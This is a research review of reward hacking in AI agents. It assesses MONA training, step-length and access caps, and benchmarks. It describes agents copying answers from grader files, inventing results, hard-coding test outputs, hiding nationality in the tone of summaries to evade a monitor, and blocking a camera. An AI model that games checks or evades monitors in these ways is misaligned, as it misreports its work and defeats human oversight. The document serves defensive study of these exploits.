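A longer task gives an agent more time to get stuck. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that rarely broke a safety rule straight away, but did so after repeated obstacles made it seem impossible to complete the task within the rules. Without cues that the task was urgent, agents in the same situation refused to continue. Breaking a safety rule isn't the same as fooling a check, but if agents also turn to exploits when they get stuck, exploits would become more common as tasks get longer.

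If agents exploit tasks because they get stuck, letting them stop and ask for human help should reduce exploits even when the task is just as long. Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option on their contradictory coding tasks. GPT-5's exploit rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

Roth and colleagues' games help separate difficulty from length. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers raised the number of disks from three to seven, which made the game harder and raised the minimum number of moves from 7 to 127. In Wordle, they cut the number of guesses from six to two, which made the game harder but shorter. Exploits generally became more common in both games, so difficulty can raise the exploit rate even when a task doesn't get longer.

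But in the prediction tasks of Prasad and colleagues, agents used the shortcuts less often when the datasets were larger. The suggested reason is that more data made the real pattern easier to learn, which made the honest approach more attractive. This would also fit Thaman's finding that agents used more exploits on harder versions of a task.

For the phone company, short steps may therefore not reduce the main source of pressure, because an honest predictor falls short of the required accuracy whether the agent writing the report has ten actions or a thousand. A longer job made up of easy tasks that the agent can check itself might well produce fewer exploits.

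### Varying the size of the step

No published study appears to have counted exploits while changing only the size of the steps. A few come close.

Roth and colleagues' Wordle test limits the agent's moves without changing the game or the available shortcuts, and agents used more exploits under tighter limits. But reading files didn't count as a move, so the limit restricted honest play and not the exploit. A cap on all actions would restrict both. Agents used the planted answer less when the researchers made it harder to reach, first by burying it in folders and finally by encrypting it. A cap that made the exploit harder to complete might have a similar effect.

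Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, varied how much models could reason before acting in eight settings, including customer service, data entry and coding. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the low and high reasoning levels allowed 2,480 and 16,000 tokens. Overall, all six models exploited the tasks more often at the high level, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and every model had at least one setting where it exploited the task less often at the high level. With reasoning turned off, the two Claude models exploited the tasks at least as often as they did with it on. Limiting reasoning is therefore at best a weak protection, and these experiments provide little evidence about the effect of limiting how much a model can do.

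*CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, varied the limit on actions between 20, 30 and 40 on identical scenarios, but compared how often agents completed the task, not how often they exploited it. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the 20-action limit in 89% of rounds, and its success rate rose from 3% to 13% when the limit was 40. Claude Opus 5 reached the 20-action limit in only 0.5% of rounds, and its success rate rose by less than two percentage points with more actions. The same limit can therefore restrict a weak model much more than a strong one, which is a problem if the strong model is also more capable of an elaborate exploit.

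Counting exploits in a comparison like this would show what a length cap does on its own. Researchers could also use Thaman's chains to test whether anything builds up from one task to the next. They could give a whole chain to one agent, then give each task in it to a fresh agent that receives only the files it needs. If both arrangements produced the same number of exploits, the extra opportunities in longer chains would be enough to explain why exploits rise with length. If the single agent produced more, something it carried from task to task would be responsible, such as a plan, a habit or knowledge of a flaw, and preventing that carryover would be worth the trouble.

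## How far ahead training rewards reach

Under ordinary RL, an agent can learn a multi-step exploit without carrying a plan from one step to the next. Suppose the phone company trains its agent on thousands of customer files, starts every step with an empty context, and gives a reward whenever the final report passes the check. If the agent happens to renumber the records in a few jobs and to use the record number as an input in some of the same jobs, training strengthens both habits. The agent may end up renumbering every file it cleans without working out what the new numbers are for.

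Capping the length and context of each step doesn't stop training from rewarding an early step for a later result. The training algorithm assigns credit afterwards from a record of the whole job, so it can link steps that the agent never saw together. To remove the incentive for multi-step exploits, the company has to change how far back a reward counts.

### Four objectives

Write r_i for the reward for step i, and T for the last step of the task. Ordinary RL looks for the behaviour at step i that gives the highest expected value of

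r_i + γ r_{i+1} + γ² r_{i+2} + … + γ^{T−i} r_T.

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When it is 1, a reward at the end of the task counts as much towards the first step as towards the last. When it is smaller, that reward counts less towards earlier steps.

One-step, or myopic, optimization keeps only the first term, r_i, which is the same as setting γ to 0. This removes the incentive to prepare an exploit for a later step, but also the incentive to prepare anything else. If the phone company rewarded only the final report, the agent would learn nothing about cleaning data.

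MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", fills this gap with a second reward. At step i, training looks for the highest value of

r^I_i + r^A_i,

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an approval reward, an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a hand-written rule, but must not see what the action actually led to. At the phone company, someone who knows what makes data useful for prediction could score the cleaned file before anyone trains a predictor on it.

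Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version between MONA and ordinary RL, which looks for the highest expected value of

r^I_i + γ r^I_{i+1} + … + γ^M r^I_{i+M} + r^A_{i+M+1}.

Here M is the number of later steps whose rewards still count, and the approval reward stands in for everything after them. A discount factor shrinks distant rewards gradually, whereas M cuts them off. But a reward past the cut-off can still matter indirectly. If it is just out of range for the first step, it may count for the second and change what the agent does there, which can change which first step works best.

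Rewarding every step separately doesn't make training short-sighted if the algorithm still adds the rewards up. In *43*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said that "process supervision" now usually means this combination. He also said that ordinary chatbot training is already close to MONA, because it typically optimizes one reply at a time for people's approval. But for a long job, a developer using MONA might let an agent work for an hour and reward it for having a good approach, instead of letting it work for a day and rewarding the final result.

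### A toy example

Take the task in which an agent writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them. The rewards below are invented.

| Choice in the first step | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest tests | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Easy tests | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.9 |

Under ordinary RL with γ = 1, honest tests lead to a total reward of 1.6 and easy tests to 1.9, so training favours the easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's reward, which is 1.0 for honest tests and 0.95 for easy ones, so it favours the honest tests. The MONA agent then earns 0.6 for its code, while the ordinary RL agent earns 0.95, so the MONA agent looks like the worse programmer.

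Only severe discounting would change what ordinary RL learns. The honest tests earn a higher return only if 1.0 + 0.6γ > 0.95 + 0.95γ, which requires a discount factor γ below about 0.14.

A stricter judge might not help either. With γ = 1, the judge would have to score the easy tests below 0.65 for the honest route to earn more. In the real experiment, the reward for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the reward for the code. With that weighting, the honest route in the example earns 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, while the easy route earns 0.95 even if the judge gives the easy tests zero. The weighting doesn't change MONA's choice, because it shrinks both test scores by the same factor.

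MONA trains the agent to write honest tests only because they score 0.05 higher than the easy tests. The overseer doesn't have to know that the exploit exists, but does have to rate the honest tests at least slightly higher. If both kinds of test scored 1.0, MONA would not train the agent towards either. If the overseer slightly preferred the easy tests, perhaps because they are tidier, MONA would train the agent to write them.

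### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues also express the difference as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could earn more reward by controlling that thing directly. These incentives can be found using a diagram with an arrow from each part of the task to whatever it affects. The path to look for runs from the agent's action, through the thing in question, to a reward used to evaluate that action in training.

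Under ordinary RL, such paths run through every later state of the task and every later reward, whereas under MONA they run only through the action's immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval reward. Later rewards don't count towards the action. An agent trained with MONA to clean data would therefore have no incentive to influence the predictor's measured accuracy, but it would still have an incentive to make the cleaned file look good to the overseer, honestly or not.

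The theorem describes what training rewards, which is not quite the same as what an agent will do. To test whether the difference in incentives changes behaviour, Farquhar and colleagues trained agents on three tasks. They used the same rewards for both methods and varied only how far back the rewards counted.

### Writing tests, then code

The agent in the first experiment was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. It read a short programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. It then received the problem again with its own tests and wrote the code. It gave a single reply at each step, under instructions not to write out any reasoning.

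A fixed copy of the same model judged the tests. A test earned one point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, and 0.3 points if only one of these was true. The judge was not told to consider whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code's reward was the share of the tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. A separate set of good tests, not used in training, measured how well the code worked.

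Under ordinary RL, the agent's measured reward rose while its code did badly on the separate tests. After a few hundred rounds of training, it was writing narrower tests than the MONA agent. For a problem about capitalizing letters in each word of a text, for example, nearly all its tests used a single word. After about 500 rounds, the exploit was obvious. When asked for a function that sorts a list, the agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then a function that returned the list unchanged. Later it mostly repeated one test and wrote code that always returned the same value.

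The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code. Its answer to the sorting problem simply sorted the list. This pattern held across ten training runs for each method. Both agents tried the exploit during training, so the MONA agent didn't succeed just because it never found the exploit.

This result is a serious problem for the argument that short steps are enough. The task had only two steps, each about as short as a step can be. The agent had no room to write down a plan, and a check followed each step, yet it still learned a multi-step exploit through ordinary RL, which supplied whatever foresight the exploit needed.

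The experiment leaves more doubt about why MONA worked. If the judge had looked only at correctness, ten copies of a trivial test would have scored as well as ten thorough ones, and MONA training would not have favored either. When Filan raised this, Lindner replied that the judge probably also scored thorough tests somewhat higher, although nobody had told it to, and that this was probably the main reason the MONA agent avoided trivial ones. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner argued that the imperfect judge is the more realistic case, since a person who can't evaluate tests properly would still find ten identical ones odd. That seems right for an exploit this crude, but an overseer might not notice a subtler one.

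The agent also started out artificially weak. Gemini 1.5 Flash was already good at problems like these, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training. They acknowledge that this probably affected what the agent tried and learned.

### Deciding loans from a rewritten text

In the second experiment, the loan task, a context cap meant that the agent no longer had the original application when it made the decision. A language model monitored the agent's summary of the application and penalized any direct or indirect reference to nationality.

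In the artificial data, the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. An honest rule, accepting people whose income exceeded their expenses, was right 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best score for an honest agent was

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The MONA agent reached about that score, but the ordinary RL agent clearly exceeded it, which should be impossible without using nationality. Yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalize in either agent's summaries, and the average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

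To confirm that the summaries were conveying nationality, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the same answer as correct. The ordinary RL agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. The ordinary agent's summaries conveyed nationality through their tone. In one pair of applications, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described the finances favourably and called the job stable when the teacher was Welsh, but when the teacher was English, it warned that the margin was extremely low and suggested checking the employment history.

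The early form of this exploit needed little coordination between the steps and worked nearly as well when an untrained copy of the model made the decision. The later form worked better when the trained agent made the decision, since it had learned to read its own hints. A company that replaced the second agent with an untrained copy would therefore weaken the exploit but might not remove it.

The monitor did not cause the agent to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed the information through tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, so it rarely tried doing so openly. Checking hand-offs for forbidden content may therefore not prevent the exploit, because an agent may never try the form that the check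 can detect.

MONA's result here is also less certain than it looks. MONA removed the incentive to put hints in the summary, but it still rewarded the decision step for matching the biased answers. If summaries of Welsh and English applications differed slightly by accident, the decision step could earn reward by using the difference. Lindner conceded to Filan that this might happen with stronger training, and guessed that it hadn't happened because the agent wasn't trained hard enough or wasn't good enough at decoding. Five training runs per method are too few to show whether it would.

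Ordinary RL doesn't teach every profitable multi-step exploit, either. In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Both could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary RL to teach them this. The agents found several ways to signal to each other, including opening bids that revealed how much they could pay, but never settled into a stable arrangement. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents at once over long episodes. The result is inconclusive, but it suggests that an incentive alone may not be enough to teach agents an exploit that is hard to learn.

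### Blocking the camera

In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, the researchers could vary the optimization horizon over a longer task. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid that contains two boxes and a hole, and it is supposed to push only one box into the hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then get both into the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, and a game lasts at most 50 moves.

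The exploit always earns more than honest play. Even if it takes all 50 moves, it earns 2 − 0.50 = 1.50, while a single box can't earn more than 1. Each move is one action, so this experiment varies how many actions ahead the rewards reach.

The overseer's approval was calculated from how well an agent would do if it played honestly from each position onwards. With this perfect approval, an agent that looked only one move ahead learned to push in one box, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. The researchers then added random noise to the approval. Short-sighted agents now often failed at the task, and agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. But even with a lot of noise, agents with some intermediate horizon did the task well without exploiting it.

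The longest safe horizon depended on the exploit. In one variation, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the exploit appeared. A developer can't use this to set the horizon precisely, because nobody knows in advance how many actions an undiscovered exploit requires.

These agents were very simple. Most of them calculated the value of every position in a table, and none was a language model. This simplicity let the researchers test whether MONA removes the reward for an exploit or just steers agents away from discovering it. Farquhar and colleagues used MONA to train a small neural network that already blocked the camera in every game. If MONA worked only by preventing discovery, the network would have kept using the exploit. Instead, it unlearned the exploit and learned to push in a single box, in about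 as many rounds as it took to learn this from scratch. All three runs had similar results.

This is the best evidence that the training horizon changes what an agent learns, and it is encouraging for developers who want to retrain a model that has already picked up bad habits. However, the approval in this test was perfect, so the exploit reliably earned less than honest play when the agent set it up. MONA would not train away a habit that doesn't lower the agent's reward in the step where it occurs.

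### Approval that depends on outcomes

Myopic training can still produce a multi-step exploit if approval is based on trying an action out instead of on an overseer's prediction of how useful it will be. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loan task. Instead of asking a language model to judge each summary, they gave the summary to a fixed copy of the agent, let it make the decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval. Training was still myopic, and the agent had no later version of itself to cooperate with. It still learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, because doing so led the fixed model to the rewarded decision.

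The toy example shows why. Suppose the overseer runs the code-writing step before scoring the tests, and adds the result to the score. The honest tests now get 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 and the easy ones 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.9, so training again favours the easy tests, even though it optimises only one step ahead. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA and ordinary RL have the same optimal behaviour in the extreme case, where the approval equals the highest total reward the agent could still earn.

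Many options lie between that extreme and a cautious overseer. An overseer could approve only actions that would help the overseer finish the task personally. This is among the safest options, but it limits the agent to plans that the overseer could carry out. The overseer could instead judge how useful an action would be if the agent continued the task. This is less restrictive, since people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have made, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases. Consulting a prediction market, in which traders bet on the result, brings the danger back. A trader who noticed the hidden nationality in a loan summary could profit by predicting a high reward, and would have no reason to tell the overseer why the reward would be high.

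The phone company faces the same choice. A data specialist who looks at the cleaned file would probably see no reason for the new record numbers. If the company instead scored each cleaned file by training a quick trial predictor on it, a predictor that used the record numbers would score nearly 100%, and the renumbering would get full approval. The second method looks more rigorous and takes less of the specialist's time, so the company could easily choose it by mistake.

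### Replacing the perfect overseer

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) re-examined the camera task. It reports that, in DeepMind's released results, the ordinary RL agents used the exploit 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the training, so these numbers make the original result more precise but do not independently confirm it.

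Heath's new experiments replaced the perfect approval with a signal a developer might have. Two simple statistical models learned from examples to estimate how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to lead to the exploit. The approval reward was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never used the exploit, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

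This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to exploit anything. With longer training, it might learn the task, the exploit, or both. The result does show that the 99.9% depended heavily on an overseer that already knew the right way to play.

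The evidence from language models has a similar gap. Lindner told Filan in June 2025 that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations of MONA but hadn't achieved them. They had started with more complex coding tasks and multi-agent tasks, but the models of the time produced sensible attempts so rarely that RL had little to reinforce. Lindner expected such experiments to be much easier with newer models. Repeating them is also worthwhile because a more capable model might be better at finding exploits that its overseer approves of.

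### Goals that reach past the rewards

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that short-sighted training might not produce short-sighted agents. If an overseer judges each action by its likely consequences, an agent can gain approval by considering those consequences too. In an example of Ngo's that Filan described to Lindner, an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time, and a person approves or rejects each paragraph by imagining where the book is going. The person imagines a book containing pro-AI propaganda but approves the first paragraph, either because the propaganda persuades them or because they expect the book to sell well. The AI is then rewarded immediately for starting a long-term manipulation.

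Lindner accepted that an agent could behave this way and still score perfectly under MONA. Lindner and Ngo disagreed about how likely training is to produce such an agent. Lindner thought that training makes small changes to a model, each of which has to earn more approval than the alternatives, and that the first move of a long exploit will usually look worse to a person than honest work. Ngo's example starts with an agent that can already plan the manipulation.

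Filan's reply narrowed the dispute to overseers who know that an action works but not why. In the phone company's case, the dangerous specialist is one who knows only from experience that renumbered files lead to higher accuracy. A specialist who sees no point in renumbering the records won't give extra approval for it, and one who understands the trick will reject it. Lindner thought such partial understanding would be rare among people using their own judgement, though a prediction market could produce it. Filan suggested that it could also arise when an agent sets up something the overseer can't see into, such as a company or another program, and the overseer knows only what it is supposed to achieve.

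It may be more common than Lindner suggests. Many practical engineering rules have the form "this tends to work", and people follow them without knowing the mechanism. An overseer who approves actions based on past results is partly rewarding outcomes, as the trial predictor would.

The agent might also have goals that didn't come from this training. Farquhar and colleagues note that developers try to give models a stable character, and that a model with one might pursue exploits that its RL training doesn't encourage. Such an agent could use one step to set up a later one because it cares about the result, even if the earlier step gets no reward for it. This is one reason MONA doesn't guarantee protection against multi-step exploits, even with perfect optimization.

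Shortening an agent's horizon also doesn't always reduce the reward it can find, so a short horizon doesn't guarantee that every exploit is out of reach. Farquhar and colleagues give a small counterexample in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. The more short-sighted agent takes the better path by luck. An agent could stumble into a long exploit in the same way, if each step happened to look good when the agent took it. They consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for exploits, and very unlikely in the real world, but they have no proof.

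### Incentives that return through an outer loop

Even the narrower claim, that the incentive is gone, depends on the rest of the training process. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this several years before MONA, using a simple game in which an agent either cooperates or defects in each round. Defecting raises its reward by 0.5 in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should still defect every time, because the loss always comes in a later round.

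With γ set to 0 and a basic learning algorithm, agents did almost always defect. The researchers then added an outer loop, a common technique that trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward and discount factor stayed the same, but with large groups, many agents now learned to cooperate. Each agent still learned from one round at a time, but the outer loop selected agents that were doing well overall, and those were often the ones whose earlier cooperation was raising their current rewards.

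Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without an outer loop. They used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, again with the discount factor γ set to 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last action will mostly cooperate just after it has cooperated, when rewards are high anyway, so the algorithm overestimated the value of cooperating. Setting the discount factor to zero is therefore not enough to show that training is short-sighted, and a developer has to test for it.

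As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the agents between several copies of the game, so that one agent's cooperation benefited whichever agent arrived next. In most settings this returned cooperation almost to its original level, though with small groups and frequent replacement it still reached 20%. The remedy didn't work well in a more complex simulation of a news service. There, the outer loop had led the recommendation system to change its users' interests faster, which made their clicks easier to predict.

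The phone company could create an outer loop without thinking of it as training, by using MONA to train twenty versions of its agent, trying each on complete jobs, and keeping the one with the most accepted reports. If one version renumbers records and uses the numbers as an input, the company will probably keep that version. In SpecBench, the search program likewise kept a fake compiler because it scored best on the visible tests. To avoid this, the company would have to choose between versions without using the score it is trying to protect, for example by having specialists judge samples of the work from each step.

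## Exploits that fit inside one step

If an agent can finish an exploit within a single step, training with short-range credit doesn't discourage it, because the reward arrives in that same step. Unreliable hand-offs don't hinder it either, because it doesn't need any.

### Three short exploits

In Thaman's log task, an honest agent would write a short program to filter the log and list the identifiers of the matching entries. o3 instead looked through the task folder and copied the finished list from a grader file that the instructions didn't mention. The answer was correct, so o3 passed the task, and the exploit was visible only in the record of which files it had opened.

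DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped far more work by inventing figures and creating an empty model file. It based the figures on how common each class was in the data to make them believable. Thaman illustrates this kind of exploit with a reconstructed example in which reading the checker, writing the figures and creating the empty file take one command each.

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not prevent an even shorter exploit. In their coding experiment, the agent sees the tests and their expected answers when it writes the code, so it can write a function that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. If a test says that the list 3, 1, 2 should become 1, 2, 3, the function checks for exactly that list and returns 1, 2, 3 without sorting anything. This takes a single reply and works even if the tests are thorough. Some agents tried it, but special cases for ten tests make a long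 function, and the small penalty for long code cancelled the exploit's advantage.

### Why a length cap misses them

A cap that leaves room for honest work can't stop a shorter exploit, and dividing the honest work into smaller steps doesn't help. The honest solution to the log task takes about eight actions, and o3's exploit takes two. With a cap of four actions per step, the honest work has to be split into two steps, and the exploit still fits into either of them. With a cap of one, the exploit needs one hand-off and the honest work needs seven, so unreliable hand-offs would harm the honest work more. The hard-coded answers take only one action, so no cap can split them up.

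Agents may also favour short exploits. Thaman argues that exploits appear when they are simpler than the honest solution, given how the agent searches for solutions. If so, a length cap mainly blocks exploits that agents had little reason to choose. A cap could still interrupt a long search for a flaw, but some searches are short. o3 found its shortcut by listing one folder, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero found one by reading one file.

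Dividing the log task could also help by letting the company inspect the filtered log before an agent extracts the identifiers. But that benefit comes from the inspection, which the company could add without limiting the agent's actions.

### Whether tight caps make matters worse

A cap might even cause exploits if it leaves too few actions to do the task honestly. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* lists strict time limits and action budgets among the sources of pressure on agents. When too few actions remain for all the required checks, an agent has to skip some checks or fail the task. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by varying the budget alone.

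Thaman's comparison of standard and hard tasks provides some indirect evidence. The hard versions offered the same openings for exploits but took more work to complete honestly. o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and the average across the 13 models doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 exploited none of the standard tasks, but 1.8% and 1.2% of the hard ones. The rate rose in all 13 models, which is very unlikely to be chance, though the increases for the two Claude models could be if taken alone.

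The hard versions had tighter time and memory budgets, but they were also harder in other ways, and none limited the number of tool calls. The result therefore provides little evidence about the effect of capping actions.

Roth and colleagues varied difficulty more cleanly in *Hack-Verifiable TextArena*, their collection of text games. The games contained planted exploits, including bugs in the code and files with answers, and software could detect when an agent used one. The Wordle bug filled in any guess that was too short with letters from the secret word, so a one-letter guess revealed most of the answer. The Tower of Hanoi bug let players put a larger disk on a smaller one.

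The researchers tested five models on three games at five levels of difficulty, running each combination ten times. The third game was a sliding-tile puzzle, which they made harder by scrambling it with up to 50 random moves instead of 5. For most models and games, exploits became more common as difficulty increased. In one Wordle game with only two guesses, an agent read the game's code before guessing, found the bug, and also looked for an answer file. Like Thaman's hard tasks, these games vary the difficulty of the work but not the length of a step, since reading files doesn't use up a guess.

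Other results suggest that pressure doesn't always lead to exploits. In a small pilot, Prasad and colleagues cut the computing budget for each experiment, set unreachable targets, and told agents that strong results were essential for a funding demonstration. They saw no clear cheating. They suspect the task was so open-ended that agents could always find another small, legitimate change to try. Roth and colleagues found that threatening to replace a losing agent made little difference overall, and that the Claude and Gemini models exploited the games less under greater pressure.

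Splitting a task may also make each part easier, which would reduce exploits if difficulty causes them. Completing one of Thaman's hard tasks honestly takes about as many tool calls as completing two standard ones. Suppose a company splits a hard task into two independent halves, and an agent exploits each half as often as it exploits a standard task. The table compares the resulting chance of at least one exploit with the rates Thaman measured.

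| Model | One standard task | Two standard tasks (calculated) | One hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 7.6% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 22.2% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 25.9% | 22.3% |

Under these assumptions, splitting the task helps with models that rarely use exploits on easy tasks. With o3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it makes an exploit more likely, because the second opportunity outweighs the benefit of easier work. The calculation is rough, because half of a hard task may be easier or harder than a standard one, and exploits in the two halves may not be independent.

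### How often agents take an available shortcut

Newer agents still take short exploits when the opportunity is obvious. In *BAITBENCH*, from August 2026, Prasad and colleagues gave seven agents one bounded assignment per run, to build the best predictor they could. Each of the three kinds of task contained a shortcut that raised the public score but failed on hidden data. Averaged over two judges, 57.1% of runs ended in an exploit. The rate was 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, although more than half of Kimi's runs recorded no experiments.

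Besides the task with repeated identifiers, one task had test rows that closely resembled training rows and had identical target values, so an agent could copy the answer from the nearest training row. The judges classed 72.5% of the solutions as exploits. In the third kind of task, every label was a coin flip, so an honest predictor could expect to be right only half the time. The exploit rate there was lower, at 16.3%. Many agents looked at the test labels, but the judges counted an exploit only if it affected the submitted solution.

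Instructions against such shortcuts reduced the average exploit rate only slightly, from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate went up.

A benchmark that plants a shortcut in every task will produce more exploits than ordinary work. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) studies coding agents that generate several candidates for their next action and have another model pick one. A judge classified only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts (0.7%) as reward hacking. Its criteria covered actions such as editing tests and copying the reference solution, so the figure isn't directly comparable with BAITBENCH's. In one run, the selecting model chose an action that tried to reach the benchmark's online code repository, reasoning that the source code probably contained the expected answer.

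The phone company's risk therefore depends heavily on what is in its files. If its customer data contains an accidental shortcut, the BAITBENCH rates may be the better guide to that risk. If the data is clean and the agent can't reach the checker, the company might see very few exploits.

Agents often recognised what they were doing. Prasad and colleagues had another model examine the agents' writing in the 681 runs that both judges had classed as exploits. In 59.3% of them, the agent named the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid, including 42.7% in which it identified the shortcut but presented it as a success. If general remarks about overfitting (fitting the particular data too closely) also count, agents showed some awareness in 92.4% of the runs. Many of these exploits were therefore not simple failures to notice a flaw, and a shorter assignment wouldn't make the agent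 any less willing to use one.

### Whether one-step exploits are easier to catch

Farquhar and colleagues reply that single-step exploits are often easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones. This argument, which they call pragmatic, depends on developers making each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

The three short exploits support this, at least in hindsight. A record of opened files exposes the copied identifiers, recalculating the results exposes the invented figures, and a few new tests expose the hard-coded answers. None of these checks requires reconstructing a plan spread over several steps. The evidence can also be short. When a BAITBENCH exploit was directly visible in the submitted code, the lines the judges cited made up a median of 8.7% of that code.

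But an exploit that a simple test would expose can still succeed every time if nobody runs that test. The invented figures passed every automatic check that the agent knew about, and the copied identifiers were correct.

The length of a "single step" also matters. In Farquhar and colleagues' language-model experiments, each step was one reply, whereas a bounded assignment may involve dozens of tool calls. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 examples of honest and exploitative behaviour. The best classified more than 93% of the examples correctly. However, on two collections of long tool-use records, the four strongest detectors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other collections. The share of exploits they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower.

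Quan and colleagues caution that the collections also differ in their tasks, types of exploit and labelling methods, so length may not explain the gap. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every exploit within one assignment is easy to spot. An overseer can check a single reply much more easily than a record of thirty tool calls, even if an exploit in either would count as single-step.

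Reading an agent's reasoning helps a monitor catch exploits, but not reliably, so the monitor needs to examine the code too. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale, so a monitor that relied on such statements would miss the other 28%. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that coding models trained with RL learned to exploit their tests even when their instructions prohibited it. Their written reasoning often hid or disguised the exploit, although the training did not reward concealment.

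Agents' final reports may be more useful. In BAITBENCH, telling agents to avoid invalid shortcuts often changed what they wrote even when it didn't change what they did. Among matched pairs of runs that ended in an exploit both with and without this instruction, the share of agents that explicitly questioned the method rose from 9.7% without it to 26.5% with it. A company that read these reports would catch some exploits with little effort, though it would still miss most of them.

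The claim that one-step exploits do less harm is harder to assess. A short step with few permissions limits what an agent can change before someone looks at the result, although a single action can still send a message that nobody can take back. The phone company's two original exploits fit the claim, since the invented 93% leaves it with a predictor that is right 80% of the time and the renumbering trick leaves it with a worthless one. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's exploit also took only one step, and it left no model.

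Exploits that seem harmless may also cause harm beyond the task itself if a model learns them during training. Quan and colleagues cite 2025 research by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that models that learned to exploit their training tasks could go on to misbehave more widely, including by cooperating with malicious actors and attempting sabotage. A developer who accepts single-step exploits because they are easy to catch therefore needs to actually catch them and avoid rewarding them.

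### Which caps help

To find out which of the benchmark's defences mattered most, Thaman tested the four of them one at a time as well as together.

| Defence | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% |
| Random file names or codes that the agent must carry through its work | 5.2% |
| Protected evaluation | 3.8% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| All four together | 0.8% |

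The success rate barely changed, from 83.2% without the defences to 82.8% with all four. Protected evaluation, which combined strict format checks with protection for the grading files, had the largest individual effect. Reduced file access, which came second, gave the agent read-only copies of the current task's inputs and any earlier results it needed, along with folders for its own work. o3 solved the log task legitimately once the grader's file was gone.

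The defences worked better together than their separate effects suggest. If each had removed its share of exploits independently, about 1.3% of runs would still have contained an exploit, compared with the 0.8% that Thaman measured. One possible reason is that an agent blocked from one shortcut may look for another. For example, removing the answers may only lead the agent to edit the checker, if it still can.

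Of the three kinds of step cap, a limit on tools and access therefore has the clearest effect on one-step exploits. It can remove the answer file or stop the agent from changing the checker, however many actions the agent has left. A limit on context can help when the exploit depends on details of the check, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, but only if the agent has no tool to look up those details. A limit on length does almost nothing to prevent exploits that are shorter than the honest work.

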